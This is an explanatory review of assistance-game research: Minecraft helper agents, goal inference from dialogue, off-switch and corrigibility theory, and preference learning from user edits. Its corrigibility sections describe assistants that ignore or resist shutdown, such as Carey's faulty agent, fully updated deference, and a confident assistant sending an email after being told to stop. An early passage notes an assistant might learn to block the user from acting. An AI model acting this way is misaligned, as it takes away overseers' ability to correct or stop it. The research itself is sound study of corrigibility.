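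The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The user and the assistant build a house together, but only the user sees the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types (counting air). On each turn, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Both players gain 1 point when an action brings the building one step closer to the plan, and lose 1 point when an action takes it one step further away.

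The players can't talk, so the assistant can't ask questions. It can instead wait and watch, which, like asking, takes time and provides information. It can also start on work that requires little knowledge of the plan, such as digging the foundation. If a block has probability p of being right, placing it earns 2p − 1 points on average, so the assistant should usually wait until it is more than 50% sure of a block before placing it.

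As in CIRL, fixing a model of the user turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried to solve it with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. The PPO assistant didn't save a simulated user any work. The user placed and broke 203 blocks with the assistant, compared with 200 alone.

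The researchers attribute the PPO assistant's inaction to noise in the reward. The assistant and the user share their points, so the assistant's score also depends on what the user does. Even acting on a sensible guess about the plan sometimes loses a point, and a game can last 1,500 turns. From this noisy signal, PPO has to learn both to predict the plan and to act on its predictions. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing.

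The assistant did slightly better, building 7% of the house, when the researchers rewarded it only for its own actions and gave it extra encouragement to place correct blocks. However, they warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own actions might learn to stop the user from acting so that it could do the work instead.

### Four predictions and a search

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the reward for each move and the position that follows. In an assistance game, both depend on θ, which the assistant can't see, so AssistanceZero learns to predict them. Its network reads the history of the game so far and has four outputs, or *heads*:

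- the policy head gives a probability for each action the assistant might take;
- the value head estimates the total reward still to come;
- the reward-parameter head gives the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house;
- the user-action head gives the probability of each action the user might take next.

The third head outputs a simplified version of the assistant's belief about θ. It treats each position separately, so it can't represent a belief that the walls are either all wood or all stone. But the reward for a block depends only on the plan at that position, so separate probabilities are enough to calculate the reward.

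To choose an action, the assistant simulates many continuations of the game, a technique called *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each simulation proceeds as follows.

1. At history h, the search picks the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c π(a | h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average result of a so far, π is the probability from the policy head, N(h) and N(h, a) count earlier visits to h and earlier tries of a, and c sets how readily the search tries something new.
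2. It draws a user action u from the user-action head and works out the next state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the belief, as Σ p(θ | h′) R(s, u, a; θ), where h′ is the history including both new actions.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it hasn't tried before, and uses the value head to estimate the rest.
5. It adds up the rewards and updates Q for every action along the way.

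The assistant then favours the actions that the search tried most often. The network revises its belief after each imagined user action, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn by waiting. The search therefore includes the value of information without calculating it separately.

Training alternates between playing games with this search and adjusting the network. The policy head learns to imitate the search, and the value head learns to predict the rewards that follow. The other two heads learn from the true plan and the simulated user's actions. Another term stops the belief from shifting towards the most recent houses. In a smaller test, the assistant built 25% of the house with this term and 18% without it. An assistant with no memory of earlier turns built nothing useful.

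With the same simulated user as in the PPO tests, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the user's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well using only the policy head, without search, so its advantage comes from better training and not from more computation during play.

### Eight models of the builder

All of this depends on the user model the assistant trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight user models with the recordings. Two models learned only to maximise reward, one with AlphaZero and the other with PPO, set up to approximate Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated the recorded people, with one trained on the sessions in which they built alone, one on those in which a human expert helped, and one on both. The last three used a method called piKL to combine each imitation model with a search for higher reward.

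| User model | Prediction error (lower is better) | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation (three models) | 1.89 to 2.13 | 30% to 41% |
| Imitation with search (three models) | 1.98 to 2.25 | 66% to 75% |
| The people themselves | – | 80% |

The error is for people building alone. The reward-only models built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly, which agrees with Laidlaw and Dragan's earlier results in the cooking game. The imitation models predicted single actions best, but their small errors accumulated, so they fell behind. Imitation with search came close to people on both measures.

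The researchers then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with the reward-only models did worst, and those trained with the imitation-and-search models generally did best. The remaining tests used the imitation-and-search model based on all the recordings. This simulated user needed 245 actions when it built alone. With the AssistanceZero assistant, it needed 179, or 27% fewer, and slightly more of the house was finished at the end.

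Laidlaw and colleagues also built two assistants modelled on today's language models. The first learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games. The second started from the first and then learned to imitate the human expert who had helped in the recordings, a step called *supervised fine-tuning*. The user needed 240 actions with the first assistant and 241 with the second. But the fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise against its simulated user any number of times. The researchers did not compare against full RLHF, which is hard to apply to single moves in a building game.

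Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the fine-tuned one 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Correcting the assistant therefore took little effort, as in the second version of the contract example, so it was reasonable for the assistant to act on a guess.

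This is stronger evidence than most in this field, because the assistant helped real people after training with a simulated one. But each participant could see the complete plan and tell at a glance whether a block was wrong, whereas someone who asks for a summary has no such plan to check it against.

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the method could be applied to conversation, but they haven't built such a system. Messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of the user's task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The judge would be given the task description, so the assistant would gain nothing by merely convincing the user that it had succeeded.

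### Goals in words

The Minecraft assistant is given the form of a plan in advance, a block type for each position. A conversation has no such template, and the user's goals may change during it. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines *open-universe assistance games* for this setting. These games replace the single fixed θ of CIRL with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change, and the reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied. For example, a user first wants to buy cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for 12, and later adds that it must contain no dairy.

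Nobody can solve such a game exactly, so the paper's method, GOOD, uses language models to approximate each step. It keeps several candidate lists of goals in ordinary language, and after each exchange with the user it does the following:

1. A language model reads the conversation and proposes new lists, which may include goals the user has only implied.
2. It removes lists that have become irrelevant or unlikely.
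3. It compares pairs of lists and decides which better represents what the user wants. The winner gains two win points and the loser two loss points. If both lists are equally likely, each gains a win point, and if both are equally unlikely, each gains a loss point.
4. The assistant treats each list's win rate as uncertain and describes it with a *Beta distribution*, a standard way to estimate a success rate from counts. With α and β as the win and loss points plus one each, the estimated rate is α / (α + β).
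5. A list counts as certain if this rate is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02. The model that chooses the next action sees which lists are certain and which aren't, and decides whether to act or to keep talking.

A simpler version replaces steps 3 and 4 with a prompt that asks for the most likely list.

Under these thresholds, a list that wins its first three comparisons counts as certain, while a list that loses one comparison needs eight wins. Two similar lists can both have win rates above 0.85, and so can a mediocre list if its rivals are poor, so the win rate is not the probability that a list is right. The variance also shrinks with every comparison, so the assistant can become more certain even when the user has said nothing new. GOOD never compares the value of a question with the drawbacks of asking it. It shows the action model what is uncertain, and that model chooses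 whether to act or ask.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. They compared it with two alternatives that kept no list of goals, one working from the full conversation and the other from a summary. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD completed the task at least as well as the alternatives, at a somewhat higher cost per round. This is a lenient standard because GOOD had seven configurations and each alternative had only one.

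A separate test on 30 multiple-choice questions suggests that ranking goals is easier than thinking of the right one. When the right answer was among 20 candidates, pairwise comparisons always found it, while asking the model directly for the most likely candidate or for a set of probabilities worked 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to come up with the candidates itself, the pairwise method was right only 33% of the time, no better than the simpler methods.

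### Simulating the answer before asking

REVOIR, a method by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, also describes the user's possible intentions in words, but it decides whether to ask by estimating the value of information. They tested it on ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in a film with several versions.

1. A language model proposes five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing each score by the total gives the weights.
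2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each of the five hypotheses. The weighted average, minus the cost of reading the answer, is the value of acting now.
3. It proposes five questions. For each question and each hypothesis, it plays a user who has that intention and writes her reply. It then revises the hypotheses and weights, drafts a new answer and scores that.
4. If the best question leads to a higher average score than acting now, after subtracting the cost of reading the question and writing the reply, the assistant asks it. Otherwise it gives the answer.

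If the user can correct a wrong answer, acting has a second source of value:

value of acting ≈ R + (1 − w_max) × Σ wₙ (Rₙ − Cₙ)

R is the expected reward from the first answer, wₙ is the weight of hypothesis n, and w_max is the largest weight. Rₙ is the reward from a second answer, given after a user with intention n corrects the first, and Cₙ is the penalty for writing that correction. 1 − w_max is a rough estimate of the probability that the user will need to correct the assistant. In the contract example, the formula gives 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.94, the same as the exact calculation.

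The weights are cruder than the probabilities in Bayes' rule. Suppose the conversation strongly supports one hypothesis, which scores 10, and is neutral about the other four, which score 5 each. The first hypothesis gets a weight of only one third, however strong the evidence for it. REVOIR also looks just one question ahead. Suppose a standard summary is worth 0.6. A tailored one is worth 1 if its length and focus are both right and 0 otherwise, and there are two equally likely options for each. After one question, the tailored summary has an expected value of 0.5, so the standard one is still better and the question seems worthless. Asking two questions, each reducing the value by 0.1, would leave 0.8, but REVOIR would never ask the first.

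In the tests on ambiguous questions, a language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. Using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and its tightest word limits, REVOIR asked 1.9 questions on average and scored 0.537. Answering immediately scored 0.495, and a model that rephrased the reference answer scored 0.619. A version of REVOIR that aimed only to reduce uncertainty scored 0.540 at best, but asked 5.3 questions. The two versions scored about the same, so REVOIR's main advantage over the uncertainty-only version is that it interrupts the user less.

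When users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR asked only 1.0 question and received 1.25 corrections on average, and its score rose to 0.564. The total of questions and corrections fell at all but the tightest of the seven word limits tested. The other methods asked more questions when corrections were available.

The second set of tests used a simulated kitchen, where the assistant cooked for users with hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. These results are for users whose profiles the assistant had not seen.

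| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask useful questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR with profiles of other users as examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Even an assistant that knew every preference satisfied only about two thirds of them, so much of the remaining failure comes from the cooking and not from uncertainty about the user. Results also depended heavily on how the assistant represented its beliefs. The REVOIR figures come from a version that keeps a separate probability for each preference. Without examples, a version that weighed complete sets of preferences satisfied only 33% to 36%.

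### Language models as user, judge and likelihood

In CIRL, the user model is a formula that someone can inspect. GOOD and REVOIR instead use a language model to judge how well a hypothesis fits the conversation, and this judgement replaces the likelihood P(u | θ) in Bayes' rule. REVOIR also uses a model to predict the user's replies and to judge whether an answer would please her. If that model is wrong about what people tend to mean, the same error can affect the hypotheses, weights, simulated replies and scores, and nothing in the calculation will reveal it.

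The tests of both methods also relied on language models, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user and language models grading the results. Ma and colleagues compared their judge with human raters on part of the data and found correlations of 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for the robot. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to reread some of the conversations. When these people preferred one of two answers, the judge agreed with them 41 times out of 57. They agreed with the simulated user on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that it rejected. A simulated user that rejects too many answers makes acting first look worse than it is.

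REVOIR coped with one unexpected kind of user. When the simulated user brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", it still gave the most accurate answers of any method in the tests without corrections. Finding out whether simulated users resemble real ones in other ways requires evidence from people.

### Reasoning models without the calculation

*AgentAbstain* (2026) cites two benchmarks that suggest even capable language models can't be relied on to judge when to ask. In one, ten language models asked too few questions, and the problem worsened as conversations got longer. In the other, models tended to make up missing details that they needed for a task.

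Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they reply. They prompted GPT-5.4-mini to think and then either ask or answer, at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. The researchers infer that the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to the question as written, not to consider whether it had understood the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 also asked few questions, and almost none when the user could correct it. That is sensible if corrections take the user little effort, but REVOIR still produced more accurate answers with the same model. Both models are small, and the strongest current models may behave differently.

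The result least favourable to REVOIR came from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. With more than minimal reasoning effort, the model scored higher by answering immediately than with any method that asked questions, including REVOIR. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, for example, it listed the actors from four versions of the film. The judge did not deduct points for length, so an answer that covered every interpretation of the question was almost certain to score well.

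An answer that covers both things the user might have meant can be a reasonable choice. In the contract example, the assistant could send the five-line version with the full-page version underneath. If having to skip the part she doesn't need reduces the answer's value to the user from 1 to 0.95, this is still slightly better than acting first and correcting later. The assistant can't do this when it can carry out only one of the things she might have meant, such as accepting or declining a meeting on her behalf.

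## Deciding when to accept correction

A user may correct an assistant without being asked, by telling it to stop or by switching it off. A system with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether uncertainty about the user's reward removes that reason.

### The off-switch game

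The assistant is considering an action that is worth U to the user. She knows U and the assistant doesn't. It has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the off switch, for a reward of U;
- switch itself off, for a reward of 0;
- announce the action and wait, so that she either allows it (reward U) or switches the assistant off (reward 0).

Suppose emailing a summary to a client is worth 10 if the user wants it sent (probability 0.6) and −20 if the report is still confidential (probability 0.4). Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the user never makes a mistake, waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because she allows the email only when it is good for her.

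Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a user is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative. Her decision provides information, so this is a case of the general rule that asking a question can't do harm on average if it takes no time or other resources to ask.

Waiting helps only if her decision depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, or if lightning cut the power, the assistant would learn nothing about U, and waiting would only add a chance of losing a good action.

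### How reliable the user has to be

Now suppose the user makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the email is good or bad. In the first case, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e. The second row of the table shows what happens if the assistant is 95% sure she wants the email sent.

| Probability that the email is good | Acting | Switching off | Waiting | Waiting is best if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
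| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 − 14e | e is below 3/7 (about 0.43) |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 − 10.5e | e is below about 0.095 |

A confident assistant therefore defers only to a very reliable user. At e = 0.1, the assistant that is 95% sure the email is good would send it even after the user says "stop". She wrongly stops a good email 9.5% of the time and rightly stops a bad one 4.5% of the time, so about two thirds of her stops are mistakes. After a stop, sending the email is still worth about 0.36 on average.

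Mishearing the user has the same effect. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in which an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. If the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and asking her first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. In this second case, the assistant does better to book without asking if it would mistake her "yes" for "no", or her "no" for "yes", more than about 1.2% of the time.

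Neth also questions the proof's assumptions that the assistant maximises expected reward and is certain that it will update its belief correctly. Some cautious decision rules, which give extra weight to the worst case, can lead an assistant to avoid information that might mislead it. Exact updating is too slow for large problems, so a real assistant could at best approximate it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a user who makes mistakes. If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

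Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope, which measures how strongly her decision responds to U. C is the event that she overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, which grows with the assistant's uncertainty. The second is the loss her interventions would cause if they were unrelated to U. A driverless car taking a toddler to nursery is fairly sure what to do, and the toddler's decisions have little to do with U, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

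If the assistant is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the user never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also found that when the assistant learns the user's utility from her imperfect choices, it will wait only if it is uncertain about that utility. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the user gained most when the assistant's uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made the assistant more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

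The argument for waiting therefore assumes that the user knows whether the action is good for her, that her decision reflects this knowledge, that the assistant has a roughly accurate estimate of how often she errs, and that consulting her has no downside. It also assumes that the assistant's own belief about U is sound.

### When obedience costs value

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared two kinds of assistant for a user who gives a series of orders. One blindly follows every order. The other treats the orders as evidence about θ and does what seems best for her. They prove that if the user isn't perfectly rational, the best assistant of the second kind earns more reward than the obedient one, because it can average out her mistakes over many orders instead of acting on each one. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders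 that are best for her.

The proof assumes that the assistant's model is correct. In simulations with ten actions and ten features that the user might care about, Milli and colleagues varied the number of features in the assistant's model. When the model included irrelevant extra features, the assistant was more obedient than it should have been but still did better than a blindly obedient one. When features were missing, the assistant was too disobedient and could do worse than blind obedience. For example, an assistant that considers only length may treat an order about tone as a mistake.

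The way the assistant estimates θ also matters. Milli and colleagues recommend choosing the θ that makes her orders most probable, without using prior probabilities. An assistant that does this follows her first order if any θ in its model would make that order the best one. A wrong value of β, the consistency parameter in Boltzmann rationality, also doesn't change how it acts. The theoretically optimal assistant, which averages over its whole belief, has neither property.

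Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The assistant obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model would have led it to obey each one if it had been the first order. If the model often fails this check, the assistant stays obedient. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. They conclude that assistants should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

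### Errors the assistant can't see

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that people want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong, possibly including the assistant's model of the user. In his example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, and the two values of θ are equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the assistant values the risky action at 54 when θ = 1.

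The faulty assistant takes the risky action whatever the user orders, because her orders are evidence about θ and the action looks good to it under both values. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ = 1, she loses 50 points, which reduces the average by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so the average is negative whatever she does. An off switch doesn't help if the assistant can ignore it, because continuing also looks better than stopping under both values of θ.

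A mistaken prior can cause the same failure. If the assistant in the email example had assigned zero probability to confidentiality, Bayes' rule would keep it at zero, and the assistant would have to interpret every "stop" as a slip.

Any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, but this does not answer Carey's objection, which concerns a safeguard meant for such failures. The theorem shows that an assistant with a sound belief will accept correction from a reliable user, but it gives no such guarantee when the belief is unsound.

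### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a related objection, the *problem of fully updated deference*. The assistant defers because the user knows something that it doesn't. If it can learn the same thing by watching or questioning her, it will eventually have no reason to defer. An assistant that foresees this may also resist being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and act on its conclusions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which an assistant with other sources of information may have an incentive to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide.

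If the assistant's conclusions about what the user wants are right, refusing her correction does her no harm by her own standards. The danger is that it learns everything it can and is still wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that thinks people want the universe filled with red paperclips, blue paperclips or yellow staples. People want none of these, so they try to switch it off. Instead of shutting down, the AI can find out which of the three they prefer and carry on.

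In an exchange with Yudkowsky in the same article, Russell replies that the AI in the example could be so wrong only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. A proper assistant starts with a weak prior, learns gradually, and acts cautiously or asks permission in the meantime. He adds that "keep observing" is itself an action. If the assistant isn't sure the user would allow it to keep observing, it should announce its plan to do so and wait. If observing is certain to be harmless, there is nothing to worry about. Even if the prior excludes the user's true reward function, she would probably still do far better than without help, as long as the prior includes a function that would give her 99.9% of the possible benefit.

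Yudkowsky answers that the assistant stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth collecting, which can happen well before it is certain. It then maximises the average over the remaining possibilities. With any learning rule anyone can now write down, he expects that average to be far from what people value. If someone did find the right rule, the assistant would do what people want, but it still wouldn't let them correct a mistake in the rule.

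The disagreement is about whether the assistant can end up with a wrong model that no evidence will correct. A broad prior over θ isn't enough to prevent this. The assistant with the 100 drafts considered the right answer from the start, but its faulty user model still led it to the wrong one. Russell's reply therefore works only if the assistant considers a broad range of user models as well as goals. Even then, some differences between goals may never show in the user's behaviour.

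### More than one round

The original game ends after one decision, so the assistant loses nothing by switching off when told to. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions. When the assistant proposes one action and the user tells it to switch off, it learns that this action is bad. The other action may be good, so the assistant doesn't take the rejected action, but it disobeys the order to switch off and proposes the other one in the next round.

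They solve this problem by adding a "wait" command, which lets her reject one action without ending the game. She can then keep "switch off" for when no available action is worthwhile. But a longer game lets the assistant propose longer plans, which are harder to judge, so her error rate is likely to rise. She can avoid this by approving one small step at a time, but few people would want a household robot that asks before it picks up each mug. Freedman and Gleave note that their disobedient assistants mostly paused or looked for more information, which is much less dangerous than carrying out a rejected plan.

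### When the assistant knows something the user doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the user knows whether the action is good. In its example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

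| Her system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user should refuse if she has version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agree if she has version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The average over all four cases is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant waits only with code for version 2.0 and runs code for version 1.0 without asking, which yields −1 at worst. Always waiting is therefore worse, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

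One remedy is for the assistant to say which version the code is for, so that she can run it only when the versions match, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed. Partial remedies, such as giving the user more information or letting the two exchange a limited number of messages, can make the best assistant defer less often. For a complicated task, the assistant may be unable to explain everything relevant in a form she has time to read.

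### Obeying "stop" as a rule

The alternative is to make the assistant obey a stop command whatever it believes about the user's reasons. In Carey's example, she can order the safe action and then a shutdown. If a built-in override enforces the shutdown, she earns 1 when the assistant works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average.

If the faulty assistant can avoid the situations in which the override applies, it will, and the override fails. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working assistant switch itself off. Carey also considers a reward equal to what the assistant would have earned by carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the assistant slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the assistant slightly better off. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a slight incentive for the assistant to keep it, but leaves the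 design open.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can guarantee all five standard criteria for accepting correction if the assistant maximises expected total reward. The paper proposes several reward functions in strict order of priority, so that the assistant considers the task only after it has met the safety requirements. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task.

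Under a strict rule, the assistant obeys mistaken commands too, but this may reduce its payoff very little. In the email example with e = 0.1, an assistant that is correctly 95% confident earns 8.45 by waiting and obeying, compared with 8.5 by acting. If it is overconfident and the true probability is 0.6, it earns 4.6 by obeying and loses 2 by acting.

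## Turning edits and conversations into written preferences

Most corrections are much milder than an order to stop. The user changes a few words of a draft and sends it. The assistant will probably make the same mistake again unless it stores something about the change. The simplest prompt-based fix is to store a written description of the preference and add it to the next prompt.

### A reason for every edit

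Gao and colleagues treat this as a problem of saving the user work. In each round t, the user supplies a context, such as an article to summarise. The assistant writes a draft y, and the user edits it into y′. The assistant's objective is to minimise

total cost = Σ Δ(yₜ, y′ₜ)

where Δ is the *edit distance*, the smallest number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. A draft that the user leaves alone costs nothing. This framework, called PRELUDE, assumes that a preference that someone could put into words drives all of the user's edits in a given context, and that an assistant that knew it would receive the fewest edits possible.

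Their algorithm, CIPHER, keeps a list of past contexts, each with a preference description. In every round it does the following:

1. It converts the new context into a vector that represents its content, and finds the k past contexts with the most similar vectors (k is 1 or 5).
2. If k is 5, a language model merges the five stored descriptions into one short phrase.
3. The assistant writes its draft with that phrase in the prompt.
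4. If the user changes almost nothing, CIPHER stores the phrase it has just used with the new context. Otherwise, the language model compares the draft with the edited text and infers a new description, which CIPHER stores instead.

Step 4 handles unedited drafts separately because a language model prompted to explain an empty edit will output that the user has no preference. The procedure adds at most three language model calls per round.

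Suppose the user has notes for a message telling her friend Tom that she can't come to dinner on Friday. The assistant knows nothing about her yet and writes: "Dear Tom, I hope you are well. I can't make dinner on Friday. Kind regards, Ana." She changes "Dear" to "Hi" and deletes "I hope you are well" and "Kind regards". Counted in whole words, that is one replacement and seven deletions, so the edit distance is 8.

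CIPHER shows the model both versions and asks for a short phrase describing her general preferences in style and formatting. The model might answer "informal, no pleasantries or sign-off", and CIPHER stores this with the vector for the dinner notes. A week later, she has notes for another friend about a trip to the cinema. CIPHER finds the dinner notes and puts their phrase into the prompt, and the new draft begins "Hi Sam" and ends with her name. She sends it unchanged, so the cost is 0, and CIPHER adds the phrase to the list again.

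Then she has to tell her manager that she will miss a dinner with a client. Her notes for this email share many words with the notes to Tom, so CIPHER may retrieve the same phrase and write a draft that is far too casual.

### Two hundred rounds with a simulated user

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER for 200 rounds on each of two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes. OpenAI's GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user. The simulated user had a separate preference for each of five kinds of document and four kinds of email. These included bullet points for encyclopedia articles, and an informal style with no closing for emails about personal problems. The assistant wasn't told which kind it was working on. The simulated user first judged whether a draft suited its preference and edited only if it didn't, because GPT-4 always changed something when asked to edit straight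 away.

| Method | Total edit distance, summaries | Total edit distance, emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all contexts, from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt, no description (best version) | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER (best version for each task) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

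CIPHER reduced the editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. It used well under half as many tokens as the method that put past edits into the prompt. Using a single description for all contexts made summaries worse than no learning, presumably because the assistant applied one document's style to all the others.

In the email task, editing clearly fell, but the test doesn't establish that CIPHER recognised what sort of email the user was writing. When CIPHER looked for similar past contexts, it found the right kind of document 66% to 82% of the time, but the right kind of email only about 26% of the time, which is no better than chance with four kinds of email. Yet its descriptions matched the right kind of email in 36% to 49% of rounds, which is difficult to reconcile with retrieval at chance.

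Three people also edited 20 drafts, some from CIPHER and some from an assistant with the true preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's drafts unchanged, compared with 77% of the other assistant's. The researchers told them which preference to apply, so the test doesn't measure how well CIPHER learns a person's own preferences.

### Trying out the description first

CIPHER failed most often when inferring the description of a user's preferences. It tended to miss that a user wanted short sentences or a second-person narrative, and merging descriptions sometimes reduced "second-person narrative" to "narrative". *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with PROSE, which tests a description before storing it.

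PROSE learns from texts the user wrote. The assistant attempts the same task using its current description of her preferences. A language model then compares the attempt with her text and revises the description, and the assistant tries again, up to five times. PROSE therefore revises a single description, whereas full prompt optimisation searches over many candidate prompts. PROSE next splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", scores each part from −2 to 2 by how strongly her earlier texts support it, and discards parts with low average scores. One discarded part, an instruction to include personal details about characters, fitted only a single passage.

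The researchers also built a new test, PLUME, because they found faults in PRELUDE. "Short", "brief" or "concise" appeared in four of its five preferences for summaries, and some preferences, such as "clear", described what language models do anyway. A draft that passed the simulated user's first check counted as needing no edits, so PRELUDE couldn't distinguish a good draft from an excellent one. Edit distance also varied substantially between drafts written from the same description.

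In PLUME, GPT-4o plays the user and writes five texts for each kind of task, and the assistant knows whose preferences it is learning. A language model then scores from −2 to 2 how well each of the assistant's drafts reflects the true preferences. The averages over four assistant models were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No description | −1.00 |
| CIPHER | 0.14 |
| CIPHER's approach with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 |
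| PROSE | 1.07 |
| Past texts in the prompt, no description | 1.37 |
| PROSE and past texts together | 1.49 |
| True preferences in the prompt | 1.83 |

PROSE beats CIPHER by 33 percentage points on a scale where 0% is the score with no description of the user's preferences and 100% is the score with the true preferences. About 21 of these points come from better-worded prompts and only 12 from the new steps. Checking the description against several texts adds less than 2 points.

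Past texts did better than PROSE's descriptions on average, although PROSE was slightly ahead with GPT-4o, the strongest assistant model in the test. Past texts conveyed structure better, such as the form of a tweet, while descriptions conveyed tone better. In a comparison, 16 people preferred drafts based on both to drafts based on past texts alone 69% of the time. PROSE needs about six times as many tokens to learn a description as the simpler approach with the same prompts, but the finished description takes up about a tenth as much of the prompt as the texts would.

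### Training the summariser

CIPHER and PROSE leave the description to a general-purpose language model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *POPI*, train a model specifically for this job. It reads evidence about a user, such as four pairs of responses and her choice from each, and writes a summary z. A second model, which stays frozen at this stage, then receives a new prompt x for which the researchers know the response she preferred (y⁺) and the one she rejected (y⁻). The summary earns the reward

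log σ( β [ log P(y⁺ | x, z)/P₀(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x, z)/P₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

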